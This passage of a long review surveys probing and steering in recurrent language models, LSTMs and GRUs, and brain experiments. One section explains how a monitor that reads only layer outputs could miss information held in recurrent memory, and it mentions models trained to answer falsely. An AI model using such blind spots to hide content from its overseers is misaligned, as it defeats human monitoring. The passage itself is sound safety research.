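Let ε = 1, a·q = 0.5 and b·u = 4. Before any forgetting, the edit would raise the logit by 2. After three tokens with forget gates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, G = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684, and the rise is 1.37. With a gate of 0.9 at every token, the rise would be 0.70 after ten tokens and 0.01 after fifty. With a gate of 0.99, it would still be 1.21 after fifty. A single gate near zero would remove almost all of the edit in one step.

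The model can also overwrite an edit. In step 3 of the update, a new write first corrects whatever the memory holds under the same key. If a later key has length 1 and points exactly along a, with β = 0.8, only 20% of the edit survives, not counting any further forgetting. The formula leaves out this overwriting, so it should work best when later keys are nearly perpendicular to a.

Young reports that the formula explains 98% of the variation in measured logit changes. The main text describes it as having no fitted parameters, but the appendix fits a scale factor for each combination of prompt, atom and output word. A stricter test used the formula to predict the effects of new edits in advance. The predicted direction was right in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the predicted and measured sizes had a correlation of only 0.16. An experimenter could use the formula to choose the direction of an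 edit, but couldn't rely on it to set the strength.

### Changing what the model writes

Young used the formula to push the small Qwen model towards chosen words, writing to three consecutive positions at three times the size of the model's own writes. Across four groups of target words, the share of continuations containing the word rose from 8.3% to 25.0%. For words the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, it rose from 33.3% to 100%, and in the other three groups it stayed at 0%. The direction came from the model's output weights, not from a learned atom, so this success isn't evidence that the dictionary is useful for steering. Young suggests that this was the first steering edit to this kind of memory, although Paulo and colleagues had steered recurrent states two years earlier.

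Edits that did use the dictionary had mixed results. Erasing one atom lowered the probability of the word most associated with it by about 11%, but that word typically ranked around 68,000th among the model's predictions, so the change would rarely affect the text. On Qwen3.5-4B, boosting features that respond to sentence boundaries cut line breaks from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens, while boosting random features raised them to 19.0. Boosting features that respond to proper nouns, at another layer, had no effect.

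The failures show that the method's range is narrow so far. The SAE for the 4B model reconstructed the memory more accurately than the one for the 0.8B model, yet its atoms did no better than deletion. Young's explanation is that training rewards an SAE for rebuilding the whole accumulated memory, while the test requires it to match a single write. The DeltaNet result supports this. The best atoms for DeltaNet pointed almost exactly along the model's writes but still failed, perhaps because the model has no forget gate, so its memory matrix reflects the entire history more than the latest token.

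On Mamba-2, the steering edit produced no increase in target words over 3,600 trials, and the logit formula failed too. When Young retrained the SAE with a different random seed, fewer than 1% of atoms had a close match, so a monitor that relied on a particular atom would need rebuilding after every retraining. WriteSAE is also a preprint by a single author. I think it is a promising way to study one small model's memory but far from a general editing tool.

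### Amplifying a layer is not steering a concept

Mohan and colleagues reported an average gain of 8.27% at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They looked for places where Mamba forces too much information through a narrow part of the network, and chose layer 20 of Mamba-130M. Of its 768 candidate "activation subspaces", they multiplied 435 by 5 and 155 by 2.

Adding a steering vector such as (2, 1) moves every activation in the same direction. Multiplying by 5 instead moves each activation further in its own direction, so (1, 2) becomes (5, 10) and (−1, −2) becomes (−5, −10). Multiplying some coordinates by 2 and others by 5 also changes an activation's direction, but not toward any particular concept, such as honesty or French. The multiplication may not act on the memory at all, because it applies to 768 numbers per token, the width of this model's residual stream, whereas Mamba's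 memory holds several numbers for every channel.

The paper's figures also conflict. In the text, Mamba-130M has an average gain of 23.32% but a largest gain of 17.5%, on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval. An average can't exceed the largest value, and a table shows no gain on IFEval, with the model at 72.5% both with and without steering. The method amplifies the selected subspaces because removing them one at a time was supposed to do harm, but in another table, switching them off raises next-token accuracy from 63.5% to 78.0%. Amplifying them by 5 raised accuracy only from 47.0% to 48.5%, and the paper doesn't clearly explain why the two baselines differ.

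The most usable scores are for RULER, a long-context benchmark. Steering raised the average from 72.57 to 78.33 in the 130-million-parameter Mamba and from 85.14 to 86.83 in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. But the headline gain needs an independent check, because the same table lists both models at 100% accuracy on LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long documents, with inputs cut to 256 tokens.

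### What a monitor of layer outputs could miss

In the earlier example, the memory held (2, 3) under the key (1, 0), and a query of (0, 1) returned nothing. The head's output at that token contains no trace of the stored value, but a later token can still retrieve it in full. A monitor that reads only the residual stream can detect the information only when the layer stores it or when a token retrieves it. If the dangerous content comes from combining several writes that each look harmless, the monitor may not be able to detect it until retrieval, just before the model acts.

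Wang and Reid (2026) tested how much more can be read from the recurrent memory than from the residual stream in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*. They built a lens that translates memory states into words, using estimates of how small changes to the state affect the final residual stream, averaged over 1,000 passages. They also built a matching lens for the residual stream. The test prompts required the model to work out something unstated, such as which place a description refers to, before it could answer. A lens scored well if it ranked the unstated word near the top of the vocabulary.

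In Mamba-2 2.7B, the state lens beat the residual stream readout on all six kinds of task. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.795 against 0.460 on order of operations and 0.706 against 0.303 on correcting typos, but only 0.101 on poetry. In three other Mamba models, the best state lens won on four or five of the six tasks. These counts somewhat favour the state, because Wang and Reid had several versions of its lens and took the best for each task. Adding the two readouts together, without weighting, beat the residual stream alone on at least five tasks in every Mamba model.

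Their editing results were weaker. Changing the state alone could make a model name a different concept, but edits often failed when the answer required another step. For example, when an edit replaced one country with another and the model was asked which language is spoken there, it often named the new country instead of the language. In Mamba-3, a state edit that worked alone could fail when the residual stream was edited too.

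So there is direct evidence that a monitor limited to layer outputs would miss information in the recurrent memory, at least for fairly simple intermediate concepts. The evidence doesn't extend to deception. In the nearest experiment, Paulo and colleagues trained Mamba to give false answers but probed only the residual stream. Repeating it with probes on the recurrent state would show whether that access improves a safety monitor. In a hybrid model, monitoring both layer outputs and the recurrent state would still be incomplete, because the attention layers keep their own cache. Wang and Reid acknowledge this gap in their test of Nemotron-3.5, which combines Mamba-2 layers with attention.

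## How do older recurrent networks store what they remember?

The older recurrent networks are LSTMs and GRUs. In their basic form, they have no residual stream through their layers, unlike Mamba and Qwen3.5, and many have only one layer. This makes them a harder test of the idea that networks store concepts as directions.

### Gates

An LSTM carries two vectors from one token to the next, a cell c and a hidden state h. At each token it computes a candidate g, with entries between −1 and 1, and three gates, f, i and o, with entries between 0 and 1:

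c(t) = f ⊙ c(t−1) + i ⊙ g

h(t) = o ⊙ tanh(c(t))

The forget gate f sets how much of each old cell entry to keep, and the input gate i sets how much of the candidate to add. The output gate o sets how much of the cell appears in the hidden state, which the rest of the network uses.

When an LSTM's forget gate is close to 1, the new cell state is roughly the old cell state plus an update. Transformer layers update the residual stream in the same way, so an LSTM has a kind of residual stream that runs across time steps instead of layers. A vector added to the cell state can last for many words.

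A GRU keeps only one vector:

h(t) = (1 − z) ⊙ h(t−1) + z ⊙ u

Here u is the candidate and z is the update gate. The weights on the candidate and the old value sum to 1, so if the candidate's weight is 0.3, the old value's weight is 0.7. A second gate controls how much of the old state goes into u.

*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) groups LSTMs with the classical recurrent networks, whose update is generally non-linear in the old state. An edit to the state also changes the gates and the candidate at the next token, so its later effects are harder to predict than in Mamba.

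### Sentiment and grammatical number

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a one-layer LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then fitted a classifier to predict sentiment from the cell state and found that it relied almost entirely on one unit. A threshold on that unit classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

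Radford and colleagues also used the unit to control the sentiment of generated text. When they held it at 1, the network wrote positive reviews, and when they held it at −1, it wrote negative ones. The control was imperfect, since one review generated at −1 opens with "Great little item" before complaining about attaching it to a crib. They printed samples but no success rate, so we don't know how reliable the method was.

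Storing a feature in a single unit is a special case of linear representation, in which the feature's direction lines up with one axis. Radford and colleagues suggest that the gates may encourage this alignment, because they multiply the state entry by entry.

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) used probes to correct a language model's mistakes in subject-verb agreement. An English verb must agree with its subject even when other nouns come between them, as in "the author of the books writes". They trained the probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict from the states of a two-layer LSTM whether the verb should be singular or plural. Probes on the upper layer's cell were right 91% of the time on sentences where the model later gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, and 65% on sentences where it did the reverse.

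Researchers trained a separate probe at each word of a sentence to detect from an LSTM's activations whether the subject was singular or plural, then tested each probe at all the other words. Probes trained at the subject or the verb worked poorly elsewhere, while probes trained at the words in between worked at one another's positions. The LSTM seems to store number in one form at the subject and in another between the subject and the verb. A monitor trained at one point in a text could therefore miss the same information a few words later.

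To correct the model, Giulianelli and colleagues paused it just after the subject and shifted its cell and hidden state slightly in the direction that moved the probe's prediction towards the right answer. With a linear probe, this means adding a multiple of w. The model then read the rest of the sentence. Its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, a third fewer errors, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. This showed that the model used the information the probes had found, although the edit wasn't a practical way to improve the model because it needed the right answer for each sentence.

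Other errors may occur even when the network has the information it needs. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) reports that a Basque model's state largely contained the necessary grammatical information even when the model predicted the wrong word ending. The probes had two hidden layers, so they may have computed some of that information themselves rather than reading it from the state.

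### A line that counts

Probes and edits show where a network holds information, but not how it keeps that information for hundreds of words. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, using networks trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. They looked for fixed points, which are states that barely change when the network receives no input. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, they found about 500 fixed points, which lay along a nearly straight line that pointed the same way as the network's output weights.

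As the network reads a review, positive words push its state towards one end of a line, negative words push it towards the other, and neutral words hardly move it. If something pushes the state off the line, it drifts back, but it does not drift along the line. Researchers call such a structure a line attractor. The state's position along the line acts as a running count of positive against negative words, and its final position determines whether the network classifies the review as positive or negative.

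Near a fixed point, a small change to the state shrinks by some factor λ at each word, and λ differs between directions. The change lasts for roughly

τ = 1 / |ln λ|

words. A factor of 0.99 gives about 100 words and a factor of 0.999 gives about 1,000. In the Yelp network, the slowest direction had a τ of around 1,000, the next two had around 100, and the rest faded faster. The average review was about 175 words long, so only a few directions could carry information from its start to its end.

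Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the same mechanism in GRUs and simpler recurrent networks, and on two other sets of reviews. Their linear approximation predicted the next state to within about 10%, but the errors accumulated over a document, so the approximation could not replace the network.

Counting words also ignores their order, so it can't explain how a network handles phrases such as "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examined a GRU on a toy task in which "extremely" affected the next word and "not" affected the next four. The GRU still had a line attractor, but it also had directions associated with each of these words, along which activity faded faster. With more than two categories, the line becomes a higher-dimensional shape. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes N categories as needing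 N − 1 dimensions.

Sentiment and grammatical number were easy to store in a linear code because each needs about one value. On the IMDB reviews, a classifier that used only which words occurred even scored slightly higher than all four kinds of recurrent network. A network has a harder task when it must store many items in order.

### Repeating a list

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) studied how GRUs store a list of tokens. The network reads up to nine random tokens from a vocabulary of 30, then a marker, and must repeat the list in order. Each token it produces becomes its next input. Its state at the marker has to hold all its information about the list. They trained five networks of each size, from 48 to 1,024 units, and tested three hypotheses about how that state holds the list.

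The researchers first supposed that each position in a list has its own linear subspace, or set of directions. To test this, they learned a rotation of the network's state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then copied the dimensions for chosen positions from one list's state into another's and checked whether the network repeated the intended mixture of the two lists without error.

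The second hypothesis was that each subspace stores a pair of neighbouring tokens. This would suit a network that receives its own output as input, because it could use the token it has just produced to retrieve the next one.

Both hypotheses failed for the smallest networks. In these networks, the update gates of all the units closed gradually and together as the list went on, while in the largest network, different units' gates closed sharply at different positions. This suggested a third hypothesis, that the small networks store every token in the same space and mark its position by the size of its vector. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

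The table gives the share of lists that each size of network repeated perfectly, followed by the share of edits that worked under each hypothesis.

| Units | Lists repeated | One subspace per token | One subspace per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
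| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the table from Csordás and colleagues, edits to pairs of tokens worked only about half the time in 128-unit networks, and subspaces for single tokens became reliable only at 512 units. They still count the 128-unit networks among those with linear subspaces for each position, which is a stronger claim than the table supports.

### Why one direction cannot isolate one position

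Suppose a GRU reads three tokens with update gates of 1, 0.29 and 0.10. If we ignore the old state's influence on each candidate, the tokens end up with weights of about 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10, each about 0.4 times the one before. Gradually closing the gates is therefore enough to produce an onion representation, which stores each token at a different scale.

To keep the numbers simple, let the weights be 1, 0.4 and 0.16, and let there be two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). The list BAB gives the state

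1·(0, 1) + 0.4·(1, 0) + 0.16·(0, 1) = (0.40, 1.16)

All eight possible lists are:

| List | State |
|---|---|
| BBB | (0.00, 1.56) |
| BBA | (0.16, 1.40) |
| BAB | (0.40, 1.16) |
| BAA | (0.56, 1.00) |
| ABB | (1.00, 0.56) |
| ABA | (1.16, 0.40) |
| AAB | (1.40, 0.16) |
| AAA | (1.56, 0.00) |

These states lie on a straight line, so a linear probe can only split the table at one point, giving one label to the rows above and the other to the rows below. A cut in the middle identifies the first token perfectly. But the second token runs B, B, A, A, B, B, A, A down the table, so no single cut separates the As from the Bs.

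The network can still recover the whole list by peeling off one token at a time. At (0.40, 1.16) the B entry is larger, so the first token is B. Subtracting 1·B leaves (0.40, 0.16), so the second token is A. Subtracting 0.4·A leaves (0, 0.16), so the third is B. This works for a list of any length as long as each weight is less than half the one before, because the weights of all the later tokens then add up to less than the current token's weight.

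Adding a vector still edits the list, but the vector's size determines which position changes. Adding 0.4·(B − A) turns BAB into BBB, while adding 1·(B − A) turns AAB into BAB. The edit also has to match the tokens already stored. Adding 0.4·(B − A) to ABB, whose second token is already B, gives (0.60, 0.96), which peels as BAA, so all three tokens change.

In the real networks, Csordás and colleagues learned a vector for each token and a formula for how its scale changes with position. When they held the parameters that control this change constant, the edits worked only 21% of the time.

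Standard probes failed on the small networks, as the example suggests. At 64 units, a linear probe recovered 1% of lists and a probe with a hidden layer recovered 4%, while a probe designed to peel recovered 97%. A list counts as recovered only if every token is right, so a linear probe might still recover the first token. Replacing a linear probe with an ordinary non-linear one may not be enough to recover the whole list.

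### What the onion refutes

The small GRUs are a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, and a fairly convincing one because the edits show that the network uses the code. They don't refute the weak hypothesis. GRUs with at least 512 units developed a separate subspace for each position, and linear probes recovered at least 97% of lists.

A shortage of units may not be the only reason networks use non-linear codes. Csordás and colleagues partly explain the onion this way, since 30 tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations, far more than 64 units. But 64 units were enough for a mostly linear code when they trained GRUs that did not receive their own output while repeating the list. These networks solved the task, linear probes recovered 89% of lists, and edits to pairs worked 95% of the time. The feedback seems to matter as well, because it lets the network subtract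 each token after producing it.

The onion edits also worked on the large networks, as did linear edits. Csordás and colleagues think this is because a smooth change of scale can imitate the large networks' sharper gates closely enough for the onion edits to work. A successful edit doesn't prove that the network uses the code the edit is based on, so researchers should compare different codes on the same network.

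Onions may not be common in large language models, for two reasons. An onion gives access to items only in a fixed order, so it would suit a list better than facts that a model may need at any moment. It also requires numerical precision. With a factor of 0.4, the ninth token has a weight of 0.0007, but the 16-bit format that Csordás and colleagues tried can only represent steps of about 0.008 for numbers just above 1. Their networks still worked, possibly by spreading the code across many units. However, they point out that large language models must fit an enormous number of features into a comparatively small residual stream, which could favour similar compression, though they didn't test this.

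### Sums and spirals

Later work suggests that the onion representation is less unusual than it first appears. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained GRUs to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. They then replaced the network's state with one they calculated by combining a vector for each letter with a vector for its position, adding up the results and applying a linear map. When the position vectors encoded each letter's position from both ends of the list, the GRUs produced entirely correct output from the substitute states more than 99% of the time on average.

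An onion is also a sum of this kind, but each position "vector" is a single number, such as 1, 0.4 or 0.16. McCoy and colleagues note that a linear procedure can read each item back exactly if the position vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Single numbers are all multiples of one another, so they fail this condition. The small GRUs therefore store their lists by adding vectors, as the linear hypothesis would predict, but a linear probe cannot read back the item at an arbitrary position.

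*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) tested the onion code on real words, using a 128-unit LSTM that repeats English words as sequences of phonemes, the sounds that distinguish words. In the network's code, which the paper calls a spiral, later phonemes had smaller vectors, as in an onion, but the vector for a given phoneme also rotated as the phoneme came later in the word, until it was nearly at right angles to its original direction.

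Edits that followed the spiral turned a real word into a chosen non-word 72% of the time, compared with 63% for onion edits and at most 17% for swapping subspaces. The spiral's advantage came mostly from the fourth phoneme onwards, where the sizes become too similar to tell positions apart. The spiral also used fewer learned parameters than the onion, so extra flexibility doesn't explain its higher success rate.

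A spiral may connect the two codes that Csordás and colleagues found. If the vectors turned far enough at each step, every position would have its own directions and a linear probe could read them all. Momeni and colleagues propose checking whether the angle of each turn grows with the size of the network. So far they have studied only one network, trained on one language.

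## What do brain recordings and stimulation show?

A brain is also a recurrent network. Its neurons feed signals back to one another, so its activity at one moment shapes its activity at the next. It has no transformer parts and nobody designed it to be readable, but neuroscientists have spent decades doing to brains roughly what probes and steering vectors do to language models. They use electrodes to record firing rates, the number of electrical pulses each neuron sends per second. The rates of many neurons form a vector, much like an activation. Neuroscientists can also change the brain's activity by passing a small current through an electrode, which makes the neurons around its tip fire.

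### Reading the direction of a reach

*Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* describes early experiments in which a monkey moved a handle from a central light to one of eight lights arranged in a circle. Researchers recorded single neurons in the primary motor cortex, an area that helps control movement. In about 75% of the neurons active during movement, the firing rate varied smoothly with the direction of the reach. Each neuron fired most for one preferred direction, and less the further the reach was from it. *Functional architecture of M1 cells encoding movement direction* gives the standard formula:

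f = b + k·cos(θ − p)

Here f is the neuron's firing rate, θ is the direction of movement, p is the neuron's preferred direction, b is its average firing rate, and k is how far the rate rises above b at the preferred direction.

One neuron can't identify a direction by itself. If its preferred direction is 0°, it fires equally for reaches at 30° and −30°. The population vector solves this by letting each neuron vote for its preferred direction, with a weight equal to the change in its firing rate:

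P = (f₁ − b₁)·c₁ + (f₂ − b₂)·c₂ + …

Each c is an arrow of length 1 that points in its neuron's preferred direction. Suppose four neurons all have b = 20 and k = 10, and the monkey reaches at 30°.

| Preferred direction | Arrow | Firing rate | Change | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | 28.66 | +8.66 | (8.66, 0) |
| 90° | (0, 1) | 25.00 | +5.00 | (0, 5.00) |
| 180° | (−1, 0) | 11.34 | −8.66 | (8.66, 0) |
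| 270° | (0, −1) | 15.00 | −5.00 | (0, 5.00) |

The votes add up to (17.32, 10.00), which points at 30°. Each coordinate of the population vector P is a weighted sum of firing rates plus a constant, so P is a pair of linear probes.

The population vector takes its weights from each neuron's tuning separately, whereas an ordinary probe fits all its weights together. This causes errors when the preferred directions are unevenly spread. Suppose the only neurons prefer 0°, 45° and 90°, and a reach at 0° changes their firing by 10, 7.07 and 0. Multiplying each preferred direction by its neuron's change and adding the results gives (15, 5), which points at about 18°. A regression on the same three neurons could recover 0° exactly. When researchers combined recordings of 224 tuned neurons from reaches in three dimensions, the population vector missed the true direction by about 16° on average. With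 12 neurons chosen at random, the error was about 30°.

A linear decoder can recover the direction of a reach from motor cortex activity, but this doesn't establish what the motor cortex is doing. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* supports the view that each pattern of activity mainly serves to generate the next one, rather than to represent a direction. If that is right, the population vector could still predict direction, because each reach would produce its own sequence of patterns.

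### Decoders that the brain can adapt to

A brain–computer interface connects a decoder's output to a cursor, a robotic arm or a speech synthesiser. In *Direct cortical control of 3D neuroprosthetic devices*, Taylor, Tillery and Schwartz (2002) used a population vector from only about 18 neurons to let subjects reach targets in a three-dimensional virtual environment. They compared decoding movements live, while the subject could see the result, with reconstructing them afterwards from recordings.

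Live feedback lets the brain adapt to the decoder. *Uniform and Non-uniform Perturbations in Brain-Machine Interface Task Elicit Similar Neural Strategies* cites a direct comparison in which most subjects compensated for a poor spread of preferred directions and did about equally well with different decoders, though it also notes that other decoders, linear and non-linear, have given smoother control than the population vector. Successful control is therefore weaker evidence about the brain's original code than accurate prediction from recordings. A language model with fixed weights doesn't adapt to a probe, though a model might if developers used the probe's score in training.

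Speech is harder to decode than cursor movement, and decoders have improved quickly. The review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* describes an early system that decoded attempted speech at 62 words per minute. It got 9.1% of words wrong with a vocabulary of 50 words and 23.8% wrong with 125,000. Another system reached 78 words per minute with 25% of words wrong. A more recent one got 2.5% wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary, over more than eight months of use by a person with ALS, a disease that causes progressive paralysis. Each system had a different user, so the decoders may not account for all of the differences in accuracy.

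These error rates also depend partly on language models. In *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, four arrays of 64 electrodes record from the speech area of the motor cortex, and a decoder predicts a phoneme every 80 milliseconds. Language models then convert the phonemes into likely words, which can correct many of the decoder's mistakes. Speech decoders are also generally recurrent neural networks, which are nonlinear, so their success shows that speech can be decoded from brain activity but not that the brain encodes it linearly.

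Brain recordings can be used to decode attempts to speak, which is very different from decoding a private intention. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a 45-year-old man with ALS who controls his own computer through three decoders running in parallel. One produces words when he tries to speak, and the others produce cursor movements and clicks when he imagines moving his right hand. All three depend on his cooperation, whereas a monitor for deception would have to work without the person's cooperation.

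### Recording, damaging and stimulating one area

The strongest evidence comes from the middle temporal area (MT), a motion-sensitive part of the visual cortex. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, tested MT in all three ways that matter for a probe or a steering vector. They trained monkeys to watch a patch of dots, some of which moved together while the rest moved at random. The monkeys then looked towards one of two lights to report which of two opposite directions the coordinated dots had moved in. The task was harder when fewer dots moved together.

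To test whether direction could be decoded from MT neurons, Newsome and colleagues recorded 60 of them while monkeys did the task. They calculated how well an observer could judge direction by comparing one neuron's firing with that of a hypothetical neuron that was identical but preferred the opposite direction. For 76% of the neurons, the percentage of dots that had to move together for the observer to judge direction was within a factor of two of what the monkey needed. Using one of the neurons, the observer needed 4.4%, while the monkey needed 6.1%.

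Researchers tested whether monkeys used the middle temporal area (MT) to judge motion by injecting a toxin into part of it. The share of dots that had to move together for a monkey to judge their direction rose three- to eightfold in the half of the visual field that the damaged side serves. It didn't change in the other half, and the monkeys could judge the orientation of stationary stripes as well as before. After a small injection, a monkey recovered within a week. Another monkey, whose MT was completely destroyed on one side, improved but never fully recovered, so other pathways could partly compensate for the loss.

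For the steering test, Newsome and colleagues passed a current of 10 microamps through the electrode on half of the trials, for as long as the dots were visible. The current significantly changed the monkeys' reports at 30 of the 62 sites they tested in three monkeys, and at 29 of those 30 it pushed the reports towards the direction that the stimulated neurons preferred. In one experiment, the current had the same effect as making an extra 7.7% of the dots move in that direction, and in another, an extra 20.1%.

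The results suggest that the current affected what the monkey saw, and didn't just trigger an eye movement directly. The lights were in different places in different experiments, and no eye movement consistently went with one direction of motion. Stimulation also had little or no effect when the dots appeared outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons covered. In later experiments that let monkeys answer whenever they were ready, stimulation sped up choices in the preferred direction and slowed choices in the opposite one, as extra visual evidence would.

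This crude method works because MT neurons are arranged by the direction of motion they prefer. More than 90% of them respond selectively to direction, and neighbours tend to prefer the same one. A current of this size directly activates neurons within about 85 micrometres, roughly the width of a group with the same preference. Stimulating two sites only 250 micrometres apart biased a monkey's judgements in opposite directions. If the preferences were scattered at random, the current would excite neurons whose signals opposed one another.

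Artificial networks don't usually have a map like this, but researchers don't need one to intervene precisely, because they can set every entry of an activation exactly. Optical stimulation brings brain experiments closer to that precision. Researchers make neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, then aim light at chosen cells, which need not be neighbours. They still have to know which cells to choose. Newsome and colleagues could draw on years of mapping, because neuroscientists had known since at least 1974 that some neurons in MT are selective for the direction of motion. Someone looking for a direction in a new model's activation space that represents deception has no comparable earlier work to draw on.

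### Stimulation in place of touch

Stimulation can also replace a sensation entirely. In one experiment, monkeys felt two vibrations on a fingertip and indicated whether the second was faster or slower. The researchers then replaced the second vibration with pulses of current in the part of the cortex that responds to touch. The monkeys' answers were indistinguishable from those they gave when comparing two real vibrations. Irregular pulses with the same average frequency worked almost as well as regular ones, which suggests that the exact timing mattered little.

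A brain can also learn what an artificial signal means. In *Perceiving invisible light through a somatosensory cortical prosthesis*, Thomson, Carra and Nicolelis (2013) used signals from infrared sensors on rats' heads to stimulate their touch cortex. The rats learned to use the stimulation to tell infrared sources apart, although rats can't normally see infrared light. If stimulation works after long training, the animal may have learned to interpret the signal, and the researchers may not have found the brain's own code. A network with fixed weights can't learn to interpret a steering vector this way, so a steering vector that works is better evidence of what the network already represents.

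### Patterns that are hard to produce

Neurons don't vary independently, so the activity of a large group usually stays close to a space with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons, which neuroscientists call a manifold. In the simplest case, two neurons always fire at the same rate, so their rates (x, y) have the form (t, t). A monkey could easily control a cursor whose velocity is x + y. If the experimenter reversed the cursor by using −(x + y) instead, the monkey would only have to use its existing activity patterns differently. But if the velocity were x − y, the cursor would stand still until the monkey learned to make one neuron fire more than the other.

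Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, ran a larger version of this test. Two monkeys moved a cursor with 85 to 91 recorded units in the motor cortex, whose activity mostly varied within a space of about ten dimensions, the manifold. After each monkey had mastered an easy decoder, the researchers switched to a new one. The monkeys generally regained control in the 42 sessions where patterns inside the manifold were enough, but their control generally stayed poor in the 54 sessions that required patterns outside it.

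The two kinds of decoder disrupted control about equally at first and required similar changes in the preferred directions of individual neurons, so neither factor explains the result. After learning a decoder inside the manifold, the monkeys briefly did worse when the easy decoder returned. This did not happen after they practised with a decoder outside it, which suggests that they had learned little. However, each session lasted only hours, and Sadtler and colleagues suggest that practice over several days might help.

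In the experiment, the brain had to generate the patterns itself, whereas a researcher steering a network can set the activation to (1, −1) directly. The later layers may never have received such a pattern in training, however, and could respond unpredictably. Steering with a difference of means is safer. If all the activations lie in a plane through the origin, so does the difference between any two averages, although a large multiple of it can still go far outside the usual range. Steering with a trained probe's weights is riskier, because the probe may put much of its weight on directions in which the activations barely vary.

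### When the network undoes an edit

An edit can also stay within the usual patterns and still have no lasting effect. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, showed two monkeys dots that differed in motion and colour, and used a cue to indicate which of the two to report. They recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 small clusters of neurons, mostly in separate sessions, in and near a region of prefrontal cortex that helps select eye movements. They then used linear regression to find a direction in the combined activity for each of four variables: motion, colour, the monkey's choice and the current rule.

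Single neurons mixed these variables, but the directions separated them. Motion shifted the activity along its direction even when the monkey was supposed to ignore the motion. Strong motion under the colour rule shifted the activity further than moderate motion under the motion rule, but only the moderate motion had a large effect on the monkey's choice. A probe could therefore have read the motion accurately while the monkey made almost no use of it. The result for colour was the same in one monkey but unclear in the other.

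Mante and colleagues trained an artificial recurrent network on the same task to find out how a circuit could ignore a signal it clearly receives. Like the sentiment networks, the network accumulated evidence along a line attractor. They then gave it brief pulses of motion or colour and watched what happened after each pulse ended.

A simplified version has two numbers, with the line attractor along the first. The network starts at (0, 0). A motion pulse moves it to (1, 1) and a colour pulse moves it to (1, −1), so both at first push the choice forward by 1. The state then returns to the line, but not by the shortest route. Where it lands depends on a selection vector s, which changes with the rule:

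final position on the line = s·(state after the pulse)

Suppose s is (1, 1) under the motion rule and (1, −1) under the colour rule. Under the motion rule, the motion pulse ends at 1 + 1 = 2, twice its initial effect, and the colour pulse ends at 1 − 1 = 0. Under the colour rule, the results are reversed. The irrelevant pulse has no lasting effect on the choice, even though a probe for the choice would have detected it straight after the pulse.

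A steering vector could fail in a recurrent model for the same reason. Its effect might show up in a test just after the edit and then disappear, or occur under one instruction but not another. Researchers should therefore measure the effect several steps after the edit and in more than one context.

It is less certain whether the monkeys' brains absorb irrelevant evidence this way, because only the artificial network received the pulses. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear models to the monkeys' recordings. They got about as good a fit from a model whose internal dynamics changed with the rule as from one whose dynamics stayed fixed while its inputs changed. In the model with fixed dynamics, the motion input was 38% weaker when motion was irrelevant, and the colour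 input was 22% weaker when colour was irrelevant. Stimulating the prefrontal cortex directly under both rules could help decide between the two models. If only the inputs change, the same pulse should have the same lasting effect under either rule.

Both models describe the activity well with linear dynamics as long as the rule stays the same. But they needed 13 to 18 dimensions, far more than the four variables in the task, and the inputs traced curves rather than straight lines. The code also changes during a trial. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, found an early phase in which activity builds up along a line and a later one in which it rotates. A probe fitted in one phase may therefore work poorly in the other, as happens with probes for grammatical number in LSTMs.

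The rule is the closest thing to an aim in these experiments, since it determines what the monkey is trying to report. It was linearly decodable in both monkeys. But the experimenters had taught the monkeys only two rules and cued one of them on every trial, so they had a correct label for each recording. Finding an aim that nobody has labelled, or one that the system has reason to hide, is much harder.

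## How well do the tools work in convolutional vision networks?

Neuroscientists learned what MT neurons respond to by showing monkeys many stimuli and recording which ones made each neuron fire. Researchers can do the same with an artificial network that classifies images, testing every unit on thousands of pictures. Before transformers spread to vision, most such networks were convolutional, so a large body of work covers networks with neither attention nor language.

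### Channels

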